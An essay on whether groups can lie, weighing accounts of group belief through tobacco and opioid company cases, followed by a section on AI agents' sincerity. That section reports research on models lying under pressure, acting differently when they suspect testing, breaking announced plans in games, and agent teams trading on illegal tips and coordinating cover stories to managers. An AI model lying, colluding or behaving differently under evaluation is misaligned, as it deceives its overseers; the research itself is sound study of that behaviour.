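She also describes a tobacco company whose three directors know that smoking is safe if and only if it causes none of three diseases: lung cancer, emphysema and heart disease. Each director thinks it causes a different one, so their votes follow the same pattern as the three workers' votes. All three believe smoking is dangerous, but on the premise-based account the company believes it is safe. If the company then announces that smoking is safe, Lackey counts the announcement as a lie, but on the premise-based account it is sincere.

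### Can a group choose its beliefs?

Dunn replies that nothing in the premise-based account allows a group to change its rule whenever it likes. Suppose the members adopt a rule because they sincerely think it is the most reliable, and write it into a binding charter. The rule is then fixed, and it is applied to the members' actual beliefs, which nobody chooses. Pettigrew adds that such a group could manipulate its belief only by manipulating its members' beliefs. If that counts against the premise-based account, it counts equally against Lackey's own account.

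This reply answers only the complaint about control. Even if the tobacco company had used the same rule for a century, it would still be announcing that smoking is safe when all three directors think it is dangerous. Anyone who is sure that this is a lie still has a reason to reject the account.

Pettigrew suspects that the history of the tobacco industry influences our reaction, so he replaces the directors with the scientific committee of a public health organisation. Because the stakes are high, its three members won't believe that smoking does not cause a disease unless they are more than 95% sure. Through very bad luck, their evidence is misleading. Each member is 99% sure that smoking does not cause two of the three diseases and 93% sure that it does not cause the other, which is a different disease for each member. Nobody can be surer that smoking causes none of the diseases than that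 it does not cause a particular one, so no member is more than 93% sure that smoking is safe, and none believes it.

If the committee averages its members' confidence, however, it is 97% sure of each disease that smoking doesn't cause it. Its confidence that smoking causes none of them could be anywhere from 91% to 97%, depending on how closely the risks are connected. Pettigrew thinks that if the figure is above 95%, the committee may well believe that smoking is safe and can say so without lying. If the committee treats the risks as independent, the figure is 0.97³, or just over 91%, which is too low for belief. The premise-based account doesn't distinguish these two cases, because the yes and no votes are the same in both.

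However, the committee's members think smoking is very probably safe and merely fall short of believing it, while the tobacco directors each believe it is dangerous. By Marsili's test of graded insincerity, the committee wouldn't be lying at either figure. The example is a good reason to take confidence into account when combining views, but it does not show that the directors' company is sincere.

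### Two defences of joint acceptance

Schwengerer accepts that, on the joint acceptance account, Philip Morris does not lie in Lackey's original case, and argues that this is the correct result. He thinks people rightly blame the company for a deliberate mistake in how it forms beliefs or handles evidence. If the scientific evidence belongs to the company, its belief conflicts with its own evidence. If the directors never jointly accepted the evidence as the company's, then only they have it, and the company lacks evidence it ought to have, like a physicist who protects a pet theory by avoiding every talk and article that might contain evidence against it.

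This defence is consistent, but it misdescribes what the directors did wrong. They understood the evidence and hid it, which is a different fault from handling evidence badly. Schwengerer allows that a company lies if its directors agree that smoking is harmful and the company then denies it. On his view, whether Philip Morris lied depends on which statement its directors agreed to, so a well-advised board could avoid lying by keeping the true statement off its agenda.

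De Ridder (2022) revises the account instead in *Group belief reconceived*. Following Gilbert's more recent work, he requires a group's operative members to commit jointly to speaking and acting as a single believer would. He adds that each of them must believe that the procedure that led to this commitment is reliable, meaning that it is likely to give a true answer on this occasion. The directors know that choosing a position to protect profits is not a reliable way to find out whether smoking is harmful, so the company does not believe that smoking is safe, whatever they agree. A department that assesses a merger by pooling its members' views and scoring the pros and cons can believe the result, as long as its members trust the method. Since people can't just decide to find a procedure reliable, the revision also makes group belief much less voluntary.

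De Ridder considers whether a cynical board could get around this condition. Its directors have excellent evidence that smoking increases the risk of heart disease, but they find a respected academic who doubts this and agree to defer to him. If they think their own evidence is better, they do not regard deferring to him as reliable, so the company forms no belief. If they sincerely think he knows better, the company does form one, and most of the directors would probably come to share it.

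The revised account makes divergence cases rare. Faria objects that people who trust a procedure will usually believe its results, so the account is close to a minimal summative one. De Ridder concedes that divergence is less common than Gilbert's followers supposed but thinks it remains possible. For example, a member may believe that a good procedure has gone wrong this once through bad luck.

More seriously, the revision solves only half of Lackey's problem. It explains why Philip Morris doesn't believe that smoking is safe, but not why it believes that smoking is harmful. The directors never committed the company to the view that smoking is harmful, and their private beliefs are not enough for a group belief on this account. If a liar must believe that the statement is false, the account still implies that the company has not lied.

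### Good liars and good procedures

Bill Wringe, moderating an online discussion for the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society* (2020), suggested to Lackey that a functionalist can point to the rest of the company's behaviour. While denying that smoking was harmful, the company looked for evidence that would muddy the issue and lobbied the American Medical Association, which made sense only if smoking was harmful. Lackey replied that really good liars assert, act and reason just as believers do. She added that occasional lapses prove little, because she believes that scuba diving is safe but is sometimes too afraid to dive.

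Her reply works against anyone who judges belief by public conduct alone. But liars usually act differently in private, and a company that believed its product was safe would have little reason to obscure the evidence. If a company always acted as if smoking were safe, even in its confidential planning, it would be much less obvious that it was lying.

The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright questions whether an account of group belief needs to identify lies. He wants concepts that help us regulate institutions, and he thinks the important distinction for that purpose is between good and bad ways of forming collective views. In one of his examples, Anansi, the trickster of West African folklore, makes a group's members sincerely believe the results of their own bad procedure. Bright thinks this changes nothing important, because the group had set up a procedure that would give bad results whether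 or not anyone believed them. In the Kent discussion, the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo objected that we often care what people believed, as when a court considers whether someone acted with a guilty mind. Bright answered that belief matters only indirectly if the aim is to get institutions to do what they ought to do.

Bright may be right about regulation. A government would not have to establish what any tobacco company believed before forbidding the companies to base their health claims on profits. But a smoker who asks whether Philip Morris lied is asking what the company believed, and a judgment about its procedures does not answer that question.

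Pettigrew suggests using different accounts of group belief for different purposes. A fine may be appropriate if most of the board believed what the company denied, because it affects shareholders, who will put pressure on the board. An order to change the company's rules may be appropriate if those rules produced the belief. A company could then have lied in one sense but not in another. That seems tolerable for choosing a penalty, but anyone who asks whether a group lied has to specify which kind of belief they mean.

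### Conflicting grounds

Lackey proposes the Group Agent Account, on which a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their combined grounds are not "substantively incoherent". Under the requirement about members, Philip Morris believes that smoking is harmful because its directors believe it, whatever they agree to announce.

The requirement about grounds is meant for groups whose members agree for incompatible reasons. In Dunn's example, all the members of a department think the same candidate is the best person to hire. Half want the department to thrive and think the candidate is the best researcher and teacher. The other half secretly want to destroy the department and think the candidate is the worst. Lackey denies that such a department has a group belief about who is best. Strong evidence that the candidate teaches well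 would support the belief for half the members and undermine it for the others, so it is unclear how anyone could assess the department's belief. The department also could not use the belief in its planning, because the members' reasons call for different plans.

Nagel, in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, agrees that something has gone wrong in such cases but doubts that they are all beyond assessment. She mentions an anti-vaccination group that believes a company's vaccine does not prevent serious illness. It would be strange if the group escaped criticism for this belief merely because its members had reached it for conflicting bad reasons.

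Dunn argues that Lackey's reasoning would count against her own account. Suppose a group of national security advisers all think that a foreign country is at no significant risk of collapse. Some rely mainly on its economy and others on its politics, and both look healthy. These grounds are compatible, so the advisers have a group belief on Lackey's account. If the economy then deteriorates while the politics remain stable, it is again unclear whether this undermines the group's belief, and the advisers' different reasons call for different contingency plans. If these difficulties rule out a group belief, then hardly any group has beliefs, since members seldom agree for exactly the same reasons. If the difficulties don't rule it out, Lackey needs another argument for excluding conflicting grounds.

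Pettigrew offers a more direct counterexample. All eleven directors of a tobacco company have read the same research and believe that smoking causes cancer. Six remember correctly that tobacco contains chemical A, which causes cancer in one kind of tissue, and that it does not contain chemical B, which is harmless. The other five believe that tobacco contains B, that B causes cancer in a different kind of tissue, and that A is harmless and absent from tobacco. The company announces that tobacco does not cause cancer. This is surely a lie, but the directors' grounds contradict each other, so on the Group Agent Account the company doesn't believe that tobacco causes cancer and has not lied.

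Lackey's account therefore fails the test she uses against its rivals. She could drop the requirement about grounds, but this would leave a summative account that counts operative members. Brown, in *Group belief for a reason* (2022), moves further from the summative view by arguing that a group can believe something for a reason that none of its members has for believing it. On this view, a group can have a definite reason even when its members' reasons differ.

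### What the three workers believe

The five accounts give different answers about the workers, who accept each premise by two votes to one and unanimously reject the pay sacrifice:

| Account | What does the group believe about the pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|
| Summative | It should not make the sacrifice |
| Joint acceptance | It should, if the workers have agreed to let the result of the premise votes stand as the group's view |
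| Premise-based | It should make the sacrifice |
| Group Agent Account | It should not make the sacrifice |
| Functionalist | Whichever view guides what the group does |

Two of the three workers accept each premise, so if two thirds counts as most, the summative answer implies that the group also believes that the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss is bearable. Its beliefs then contradict each other, as the results of proposition-wise majority do. The Group Agent Account has the same problem if two thirds is a significant percentage, because its conditions on the grounds for belief apply to each belief separately and do not require a group's beliefs to be consistent.

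The Group Agent Account also requires the workers' grounds for opposing the sacrifice to be compatible, and they are. Each worker objects to a different premise, and all three objections could be true at once. The workers disagree about each premise, but Worker 1's belief that the danger is serious is no reason to oppose the sacrifice, so it is not among the grounds. Lackey herself has to interpret grounds this narrowly for the company with three directors to count as lying.

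The joint acceptance answer depends on whether the workers agreed beforehand to abide by the premise votes, and the table of votes doesn't record this. If they did agree, the group believes that it should make the sacrifice. If they voted only to learn one another's opinions, the group has no belief yet. De Ridder's revision also requires the workers to trust the procedure. Workers who knew how easily three separate majority votes can lead to a false conclusion would have little reason to trust it.

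On the functionalist account, what the group believes depends on how it acts as well as how its members vote. The group behaves like someone who believes in the sacrifice if the workers give up their pay rise and buy the safety measure because of the votes, but not if they record the result and take the rise anyway. Before they do either, whether the group believes in the sacrifice depends on whether the recorded decision will guide what they do next, as the unread policy does in Ball's organisation.

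## Can a group lie when none of its members lies?

Suppose the directors of a tobacco company know that smoking is harmful, want the public to think otherwise, and hire an agency to advertise that it is safe. The agency believes them. The company has lied to the public, but no director has, because none of them told the public anything. The agency has not lied either, because it believed what it advertised. Staffel (2018) writes in *Knowledge Lies and Group Lies* that group lies are not straightforwardly related to lies told by the group's members, and this example supports her claim.

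But the directors in this case know the truth and set out to deceive people, even though someone else says the words. It is much less clear that a group can lie when none of its members or spokespeople is trying to deceive anyone.

### Speaking for someone and believing for someone

Lackey uses a principle about authority to explain how a group's words can differ from its beliefs. A person can authorise a lawyer to speak, act and even lie for them, but can't authorise anyone to believe, know or want something for them. A parent who is asked where they want to have dinner can answer "wherever my daughter wants to go", which leaves the choice to the daughter but doesn't make her wishes the parent's own. Lackey concludes that a group can do something that none of its members does if and only if it is the kind of thing one person can authorise another to do. So a group can assert what no member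 asserts, but it can't believe what no member believes.

On Lackey's view, the spokesperson doesn't lie either, because she asserts nothing in her own right. When the head of a department presents its hiring plans to the university administration, her job is to report the department's view as well as she can, whether or not she agrees with it. If someone challenges what she reports, the department has to defend it.

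The principle about authority is less secure for groups than for individuals. Lackey's own account of group belief counts only operative members, so a handful of directors can settle what a company of thousands believes. A follower of Tuomela might ask why the directors' agreement can't settle it in the same way. Lackey can reply that the directors are part of the company, whereas the lawyer is not part of her client. That is a fair reply, but it relies on a claim about what a group consists of rather than on the principle.

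The idea of authorising a lie is also odd. Lackey says that a lawyer's acts can count as mine "even when I myself am entirely ignorant of the matter". But on her definition a liar must believe that the statement is false, and nobody can hold that belief for me. So my lawyer's false statement can't be my lie if I don't know the facts, though it could be if I know them and just don't know what the lawyer has said.

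### The uninformed spokesperson

Hyska describes a company in that position. Its main product is an extended-release opioid, a painkiller with a coating that releases the drug slowly. At a press conference, a journalist asks the company's spokeswoman whether the pill is safe if someone crushes it or otherwise tampers with the coating. She is authorized to answer, but she doesn't know what the company believes and has no time to ask. She makes her best guess about the company's view and answers that the pill is still safe.

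Nearly all the directors believe the opposite. Confidential tests, which the spokeswoman could not have known about, have shown that tampering destroys the slow release and so raises the risk of overdose and addiction. The directors share this belief and have the same good evidence for it, so on Lackey's account it is the company's belief. On Lackey's account of assertion, the spokeswoman's answer is also the company's answer, so the company has told the public something it believes is false.

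Nobody has behaved dishonestly. The spokeswoman tried to state the company's view. The directors said nothing and will not hear about her answer until later. Since the company can believe something only if enough directors believe it, it also fails to notice that it has contradicted its own belief.

The company may not notice even after the directors hear what the spokeswoman said. In Hyska's example, each director has seen the test results but thinks the others haven't, so each believes that the pill is unsafe and that the rest of the board thinks it is safe. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where everyone in a group wrongly thinks their own view is unusual. The company then believes that the pill is unsafe, but it may also believe that it believes the pill is safe. Each director will take the spokeswoman's answer as an accurate report of what the others believe.

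People can be wrong about their own beliefs too, but Hyska doubts that anything quite like this can happen to one person. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that we usually settle what we believe about a question just by considering the question. To find out whether I believe that grass is green, I think about grass. On Lackey's account, a group can't do this. Its members find out whether the group believes that grass is green by thinking about one another, so they can be wrong about the group's belief even when they are right about grass.

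The case depends on treating the directors' private beliefs as the company's. On the joint acceptance account, the company has a belief about tampering only if the directors have agreed on one. Hyska's directors have never discussed the matter, so the company has not contradicted any belief of its own. Schwengerer (2024), who defends that account, argues that a group knows its own attitude only if its operative members jointly accept that the group has it. By this standard, the company doesn't know what it believes, if it believes anything.

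### Did the company intend to deceive anyone?

On Lackey's definition, the company has lied only if it also intended to be deceptive. She lets readers use whichever existing theory of group intention they prefer, and whether the company lied in Hyska's case depends on that choice.

The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that two people share an intention to do something only if, among other conditions, each of them intends it. None of the directors intends the company to mislead the journalists, because none of them knows that the question has come up. Margaret Gilbert requires the same kind of open commitment for a shared intention as for a group belief, and the directors have made none. As Hyska points out, any theory that requires members to have some attitude towards the particular act leads to the same result. On all these theories, the company did not intend to deceive, so on Lackey's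 definition it did not lie.

In Lackey's example, a Philip Morris spokesperson improvises a denial about a disease unknown to the company. The directors had given a general instruction to call smoking safe. If they gave it to mislead people, there is some case for saying that the company intended to deceive the public about this disease along with all the others. But the company has no belief about the disease, so it hasn't said anything it believes to be false. Hyska's company has the relevant belief but not the intention to deceive. On Lackey's definition, neither company has lied, unless a group can acquire the missing belief or intention in some other way.

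Functionalists think a group intends something if some state of the group plays the role of an intention, which is roughly to turn the group's beliefs and desires into action. Philosophers with a related view, such as Bryce Huebner and Deborah Tollefsen, ask whether describing the group as having the intention helps us explain and predict its behaviour. Neither approach requires any member to have the intention. Hyska says only that such views "perhaps have a shot" at finding a deceptive intention in her case.

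The case as she first describes it is probably not a group lie. A liar's statement depends on what the liar believes. If Ibbieta had thought that his comrade was in the cemetery, he would have sent the guards somewhere else. But the spokeswoman never received the test results, so she would have given the same answer if they had shown that the pill was safe to crush. The company's belief had no influence on what it said, so nothing in the company functioned as an intention to deceive.

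Hyska then adds a scheming executive. He has arranged for the spokeswoman to know nothing about the tests, and for the directors to hear about her statements only afterwards, so that nobody can say the company intended to deceive the public. He needn't hope that people will believe her. It may be enough for him that they don't find out the truth. That is the aim of what Staffel calls a knowledge lie, which is intended to keep people from knowing something true, though not necessarily from believing it.

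With the executive in place, the company's answer does depend on the tests. If they had been reassuring, he would have had no reason to keep them from the spokeswoman. A functionalist can therefore cite this dependence as evidence of an intention to mislead. Hyska doesn't settle whether that intention belongs to the company or only to him. If he is acting alone, against the company's rules, it seems to be his. If the company normally handles bad news by keeping spokespeople in the dark, and would go on doing so after he left, it is much more natural to say that the company intends to mislead.

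### Hyska's dilemma

The executive is a problem for Lackey because she wants her theory to stop groups from shifting responsibility to wherever it is most convenient. Volkswagen did this when it blamed its emissions fraud on "a couple of software engineers". National Semiconductor, which had sold untested chips to the US Defense Department, did it by taking all the blame as a company and denying that any employee deserved it. If a company can avoid lying just by keeping its spokespeople uninformed, it has another way to shift responsibility.

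Hyska argues that Lackey has to accept intentions that few or none of a group's members have. But nobody can intend something on someone else's behalf, any more than they can believe it on someone else's behalf. By Lackey's principle about authority, a group therefore can't intend what none of its members intends. If she keeps the principle, the company with the scheming executive has not lied, but if she gives it up, she loses her explanation of why groups can assert things without their members but can't believe things without them.

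Lackey could soften the principle by applying it only to things that, like assertion, can depend on someone outside the group, such as a hired lawyer. She could then allow a group to have an intention that none of its members has, provided it depends entirely on what the members think and how they interact. Hyska replies that the softened principle no longer explains why the requirements for group belief should be any stricter. If an intention can arise from the interaction of members who don't have it, it is not obvious why a belief can't.

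Lackey might defend treating belief and intention differently by pointing to her own complaint that rival accounts let a group choose its beliefs. People do choose their intentions, so it isn't a problem if a group forms an intention by voting. This justifies the different treatment, but it doesn't help with Hyska's company, where nobody voted on anything.

Lackey criticises Tollefsen's account of group testimony because it requires the group itself to intend to convey what its spokesperson says, and in the case of the unknown disease no member of Philip Morris intends to convey anything about it. She doesn't deny that a group can intend what no member intends, but she says that anyone who relies on such a substantial thesis should defend it. Her definition of lying now relies on the same thesis, and she has left the defence to others.

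Lackey could instead accept that the company hasn't lied. Much of the blame would remain, because the executive deceived the public and the company let its officers easily keep test results from the people who answer questions about safety. But she relies on our conviction that tobacco companies lied when she rejects other accounts of group belief, so it would be awkward for her to dismiss the same conviction when it counts against her own account.

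### Leaving the intention out

Marsili's definition in *Group Assertions and Group Lies* avoids the dilemma because it requires only that the group assert something it thinks is more likely to be false than true. The spokeswoman explicitly stated that the pill was safe, and she had the authority to commit the company to that claim. Based on the tests, the company thinks the claim is false, so it lied, with or without the executive.

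That is a harsh verdict on the original case. Marsili concedes in a footnote that the definition may need refining to handle misspeaking, self-deception, and other cases in which a group honestly believes it is asserting something true, although it actually believes the thing it asserts is false. Someone who means to say "Wednesday" and says "Tuesday" has asserted something she believes is false, but nobody would call her a liar.

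Hyska's company doesn't quite fit the description, because it never believes that its assertion is true. At the press conference, the directors don't know that the company is asserting anything about tampering, and when they hear about the answer, each of them knows that it is false. But the excuse for misspeaking still applies. The woman who says "Tuesday" doesn't realise what she has said, so she isn't lying, and at the press conference the company doesn't realise what it has said either.

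If we add the condition that a liar must know what it is asserting, the company didn't lie at the press conference. It does lie if it repeats the answer the following week, after the directors have heard it. This seems the right distinction. It also fits Lackey's remark that a group has to retract what a bad spokesperson says in its name, and it gives the company a reason to retract quickly.

A stricter condition would require a liar to know that it is being insincere. This makes little difference for individuals, because someone who knows what she is saying and thinks it is false can usually tell that she is insincere, but it can matter for groups. If each director thinks that the others believe the pill is safe, the company could claim for years that it is safe without knowing that it was being insincere, even though every director knew the claim was false. It is hard to see why the directors'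 ignorance of one another's views should excuse that, so the weaker condition is better.

### Honest statements and confused ones

Hormio approaches the problem from the other side, by asking what makes a group's statement honest. She has in mind highly organised groups that claim expertise in something, such as companies, universities and government agencies, and she proposes two conditions that their honest statements have to meet:

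- **Narrative coherence:** the statement doesn't conflict with the group's earlier statements, with what the group knows, or with what the relevant subgroups believe, unless there is a coherent rationale for the change.
- **Narrative intention:** if the matter falls within the group's expertise, the group has formed its position in good faith, on the best available evidence.

An honest statement can be false. Hormio imagines a group that looks carefully for the best treatment for its members and chooses one, unaware that someone has just developed a better one that few people have heard of. Its claim to have found the best treatment is false but made in good faith. A group can also honestly change its mind, because new evidence or an admission that it was wrong before counts as a rationale. Internal disagreement doesn't always make a statement dishonest either. If a stationery company's product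 developers favour one plan for a new market and its marketing team favours another, the board can honestly announce that a mixture of the two is best, provided that it can explain why and isn't denying anything the company knows.

In this sense, a group can know something that isn't common knowledge among its members. In Hormio's example, three members of a fifty-person choir book its concerts, and only they know the provisional autumn dates. The choir knows the dates because knowing them is part of the three members' role and the choir's leaders know whom to ask. The opioid company knows about its test results in the same way, even though its spokeswoman doesn't.

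Hormio applies the conditions to a fictional fossil fuel company. Its scientists report internally that climate science is reliable and the consequences may be serious. The directors sincerely disbelieve the report because they think climate change is a socialist ploy to bring in regulation, and the company advertises that the science is poorly understood. Everyone involved says what they think, but Hormio argues that the company is still lying, because the scientists' belief about whether the science is reliable counts as the company's belief. The directors' role is to decide how the company responds to the science, while judging its reliability is the scientists' role.

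This may be the best example of a group lying when none of its members does. The company's statement conflicts with a belief that its own division of labour has produced, and the people responsible for the statement had read the report. Hormio also argues that the directors' position is closer to a desire than a belief, because it ignores the evidence. That argument is less convincing, since biased beliefs are still beliefs, but the point about the scientists doesn't depend on it.

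But nobody at the company intends to deceive anyone, so Hormio faces the same difficulty as Lackey, whose definition she means to supplement. She addresses it most directly in her example of the Environmental Protection Agency, whose head denied that climate change was a top environmental crisis, although there was no new evidence that the threat was smaller than the agency had long reported. Hormio says that the announcement was a lie regardless of what he intended, and that the deception lies in the conflict between his statement and what the agency had said and knew. But such a conflict isn't an intention. If it were enough for one, the opioid company would also have intended to deceive, since its answer conflicts with its own tests.

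The agency is also a less clear case than the fossil fuel company. Hormio allows that her fossil fuel company would not be lying if it accepted the science and argued that economic concerns made immediate action unnecessary. The head of an agency has the authority to set its priorities, so a defender could say that he was only ranking climate change below other problems. But if he claimed that climate change is less dangerous than the agency's scientists had found, he contradicted what the agency knew.

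Both of these cases differ from Hyska's in what the speaker knew about the group. Hormio writes that a group lies when its spokesperson knowingly sets aside what the group knows. The agency's head almost certainly knew what it had been publishing for years, even if he disagreed with it, whereas the opioid company's spokeswoman had no access to the tests. This is a good way to tell a lie from a mistake, and it doesn't require anyone to disbelieve what they say. But it replaces the intention to deceive with something weaker, a readiness to speak for the group while ignoring what the group has found out.

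When it isn't clear what the speaker knew, Hormio suggests looking at how wide the gap is between what the group knew and what it said, and at how often it said it. Something said a few times may be an honest mistake, but she counts a repeated false message as a lie. Repetition is weaker evidence than she implies, since a spokeswoman whom nobody corrects will make the same mistake at every press conference. Repetition matters because it gives the people who know better a chance to object, so it shows little until the statement has reached them.

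Some groups are too disorganised to lie or to be honest. In a newly founded cooperative or political party, members may work towards different ends before the group has settled its aims or found reliable ways of sharing what it knows. Hormio calls this narrative confusion, and she doesn't count the resulting untrue statements as lies, because they aren't meant to deceive. The opioid company, by contrast, has a clear belief based on good evidence, but communication failed between the people who held that belief and the person who had to speak. Its answer therefore fails the test of coherence but looks like a mistake, at least the first time.

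The definitions give the following verdicts on Hyska's case, assuming that the company believes what its directors believe:

| Definition | The spokeswoman happens to be uninformed | An executive has kept her uninformed on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lackey's, with Bratman's or Gilbert's account of intention | Not a lie, because the directors share no intention to deceive | Not a lie, for the same reason |
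| Lackey's, with a functionalist account of intention | Probably not a lie, because the tests had no influence on the answer | A lie if the arrangement is the company's and not just the executive's |
| Marsili's, as it stands | A lie | A lie |
| Marsili's, if a liar must also know what it is asserting | Not a lie the first time, but a lie if the company repeats it once the directors know | The same, unless the executive's knowledge counts as the company's |
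| Hormio's conditions for honesty, with her test of knowingly setting aside what the group knows | Not an honest statement of the company's belief, but a mistake | Probably a lie, because someone at the company set the test results aside knowingly |

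## Can an AI agent be sincere, and can a system of agents believe anything?

The opioid company's spokeswoman is sincere because she believes what she tells the journalist, and nobody doubts that she has beliefs. It is harder to establish whether the three AI agents that each judge a software release unready are sincere. This report has so far treated their verdicts as their views, but a language model might produce a verdict without having a view, or produce a verdict that conflicts with its view. If either happens often, many false answers from multi-agent systems need no special explanation, because the members were never sincere.

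### What a sincere report would match

The easiest way to test the sincerity of a model's report is to compare it with what the model says when nothing is at stake. For example, an agent's report that a release is unready passes if the agent gives the same answer to a neutral question about the same test results. Anyone can run this check without looking inside the model. But it only compares the model's statements with each other, so a model that gave the same false answer everywhere would also pass.

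A report could instead match what the model's internal states encode. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that track particular facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites as evidence that models have beliefs a model trained on the board game Othello that keeps an internal representation of the board. This method does not rely on the model's words, but it is hard to tell which encoded claims the model accepts. A model has to represent the sentence "the tests passed" in order to process it, whether or not it takes the sentence to be true.

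The remaining option is to compare the report with what the model does next. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France asks the way to the capital. If an agent reports that a release isn't ready and then ships it, we have reason to doubt its report, though it may have changed its mind in between.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to connect internal states with actions. An investigator with tools for reading those states examines transcripts of the company's automated tests, and a judge model scores how far the tested model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the level at which this suspicion shapes a definite choice, compared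 with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A state that guides what a model does, whether or not the model mentions it, is much of what functionalists mean by a belief.

### Are these states beliefs?

Functionalists can most easily argue that language models believe things, since on their view it doesn't matter what a belief is made of. Ren and colleagues take a similar approach for practical purposes, defining a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question without pressure to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. Larger models pass such consistency checks more often, which is some evidence that a stable state lies behind their answers.

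A language model's ability to write in many roles doesn't show that it has no views of its own, since actors have the same ability and still have beliefs. A sceptic may suspect otherwise, because the model learns to continue text that contains every sort of opinion, and it will praise a product when told to write as a salesman and find fault when told to write as a critic. Whether it has views of its own depends on whether anything stays constant when its role changes.

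Another objection is that beliefs are about the world, while a model trained on text has dealt only with words. This has less force against agents, because an agent that runs a program's tests, reads the errors and reports them is responding to the program. Some people think that only a conscious being can believe anything. They would have to deny that companies have beliefs, unless a company's beliefs are nothing more than its members' beliefs.

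The sceptic's point about roles is the most serious of these, because it predicts something that researchers can look for.

### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

Ren and colleagues argue that developers often treat tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty. A model that knows more scores better on such tests, even if it lies whenever lying is useful. Their benchmark, MASK, measures honesty separately from factual knowledge.

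Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to misstate the claim, such as drafting a press statement. They also ask it a neutral question about the claim three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two related questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts this belief, and as inaccurate if the belief contradicts the facts. Another language model sorts the answers. The automated result matched the researchers' hand labels in 86.4% of 150 examples.

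None of the 30 models was openly honest in more than 46% of the examples. Of the ten models whose lying rates the paper lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least (26.6%) and Grok 2 lied most (63.0%). In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The benchmark also bears on the sceptic's point about roles. The researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement had been a lie. Its answer agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest. Something evidently stayed the same whether or not GPT-4o was playing the role, at least for plain factual questions.

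MASK counts some responses as lies that would not be lies on the accounts of group assertion. In some examples the model writes disinformation for somebody else to use, or continues a draft that already contains falsehoods. If a spokesperson asserts nothing in her own right, as Lackey holds, a model that drafts a client's false press release may not have asserted anything either. The examples closest to a multi-agent system are those in which the model receives facts privately and its instructions encourage it to tell the user something else. These make up 27% of the 500 private examples used to rank models, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page with the benchmark's current rankings.

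Newer models do much better. By October 2026 the highest honesty score in the rankings was 96.28%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's own tests from April 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These scores are less impressive than they look because they count every example in which the model did not lie, including evasive answers and cases where the model had no consistent belief. Scale Labs puts such cases at roughly 25% to 35% of answers, depending on the model. A model that scores 95% may therefore be openly honest only 60% to 70% of the time. A model that answered the neutral questions at random would seldom be counted as lying.

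A high score also doesn't carry over to every kind of report. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commercial guide to a later set of Anthropic's tests, says that 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries of code were dishonest, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. The figures are second-hand, and the guide's summary doesn't explain the test. If they are right, a model that resists pressure to lie about poverty statistics can still misdescribe code in most of its summaries. Agents in a working system mostly report on that kind of work.

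Models may also be more honest in tests than elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models said more often than other recent ones that they suspected they were being tested, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. cheema complains that the company measures how often the suspicion arises but says little about in which direction, or how much, it changes the model's behaviour.

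### Announced plans and next moves

People can be insincere about their plans as well as about facts. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) looks for insincerity about plans in a game with 20 agents. Each agent builds up industry and military force and can attack one neighbour per turn, and everyone loses if the shared biosphere runs out. In most versions, the agents also announce whether they will attack on the next turn, and whom.

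The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with the moves that followed. When the instructions did not mention lying, 44% of announcements did not match the move, compared with 65% when the instructions expressly allowed lying. Most mismatches were bluffs, in which an agent threatened somebody and then attacked nobody, or diversions, in which it attacked somebody else. In at most about 2% of announcements, an agent announced peace and then attacked. Showing agents a record of their neighbours' past truthfulness made these betrayals rarer but left the overall rate of mismatches about the same.

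The study counts every mismatch as a lie, but the 44% probably mixes lies with changed plans. Marsili's faculty lies because it intends to accept the donor's money when it promises not to. An agent in the game, however, sees its neighbours' announcements and current forces before it moves. If it threatens a weak neighbour and then finds that the neighbour has armed itself, it has a good reason to hold back, and its threat may have been sincere.

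The rise to 65% is better evidence of insincerity, because the researchers changed only the permission to lie. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34%. But it may instead reflect a change in how the game unfolds once agents have that permission, which could give them more reasons to change course. Privately asking each agent what it intended to do, as it made its announcement, would have given stronger evidence. The study came out of a five-day workshop and used one model, so it is best read as a warning that agents' stated plans are unreliable, whatever the reason.

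Agents can also mislead without saying anything false. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents play 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors kill off a crew that is trying to identify them. Deceptive agents mostly hedged and stayed vague, and rarely told outright falsehoods. Such statements aren't lies on Marsili's account, but they aren't sincere reports of the speaker's view either, so a program that counted one as a vote would be counting a view that no agent holds.

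### Agreeing on a cover story

Some groups of agents lie in the ordinary way. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates a firm in which one agent gathers market information, a second recommends what to do, and a third makes the trade and explains it to management. The agents receive a confidential tip about a merger, and trading on it would be illegal. Their instructions don't tell them to use the tip, hide it or coordinate a story.

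Across seven openly available models, single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and teams of three in 68.2%. The manager then asked directly about the trade. Single agents kept up a false explanation through this questioning in 31.0% of all runs, and teams in 62.2%. The transcripts contain shared cover stories and coordinated justifications.

Single agents kept up the deception in about 88% of the runs in which they made the trade, and teams in about 91% (the second pair of figures divided by the first). Working in a team therefore made agents much more likely to make the trade, but only slightly more likely to keep up the deception once they had.

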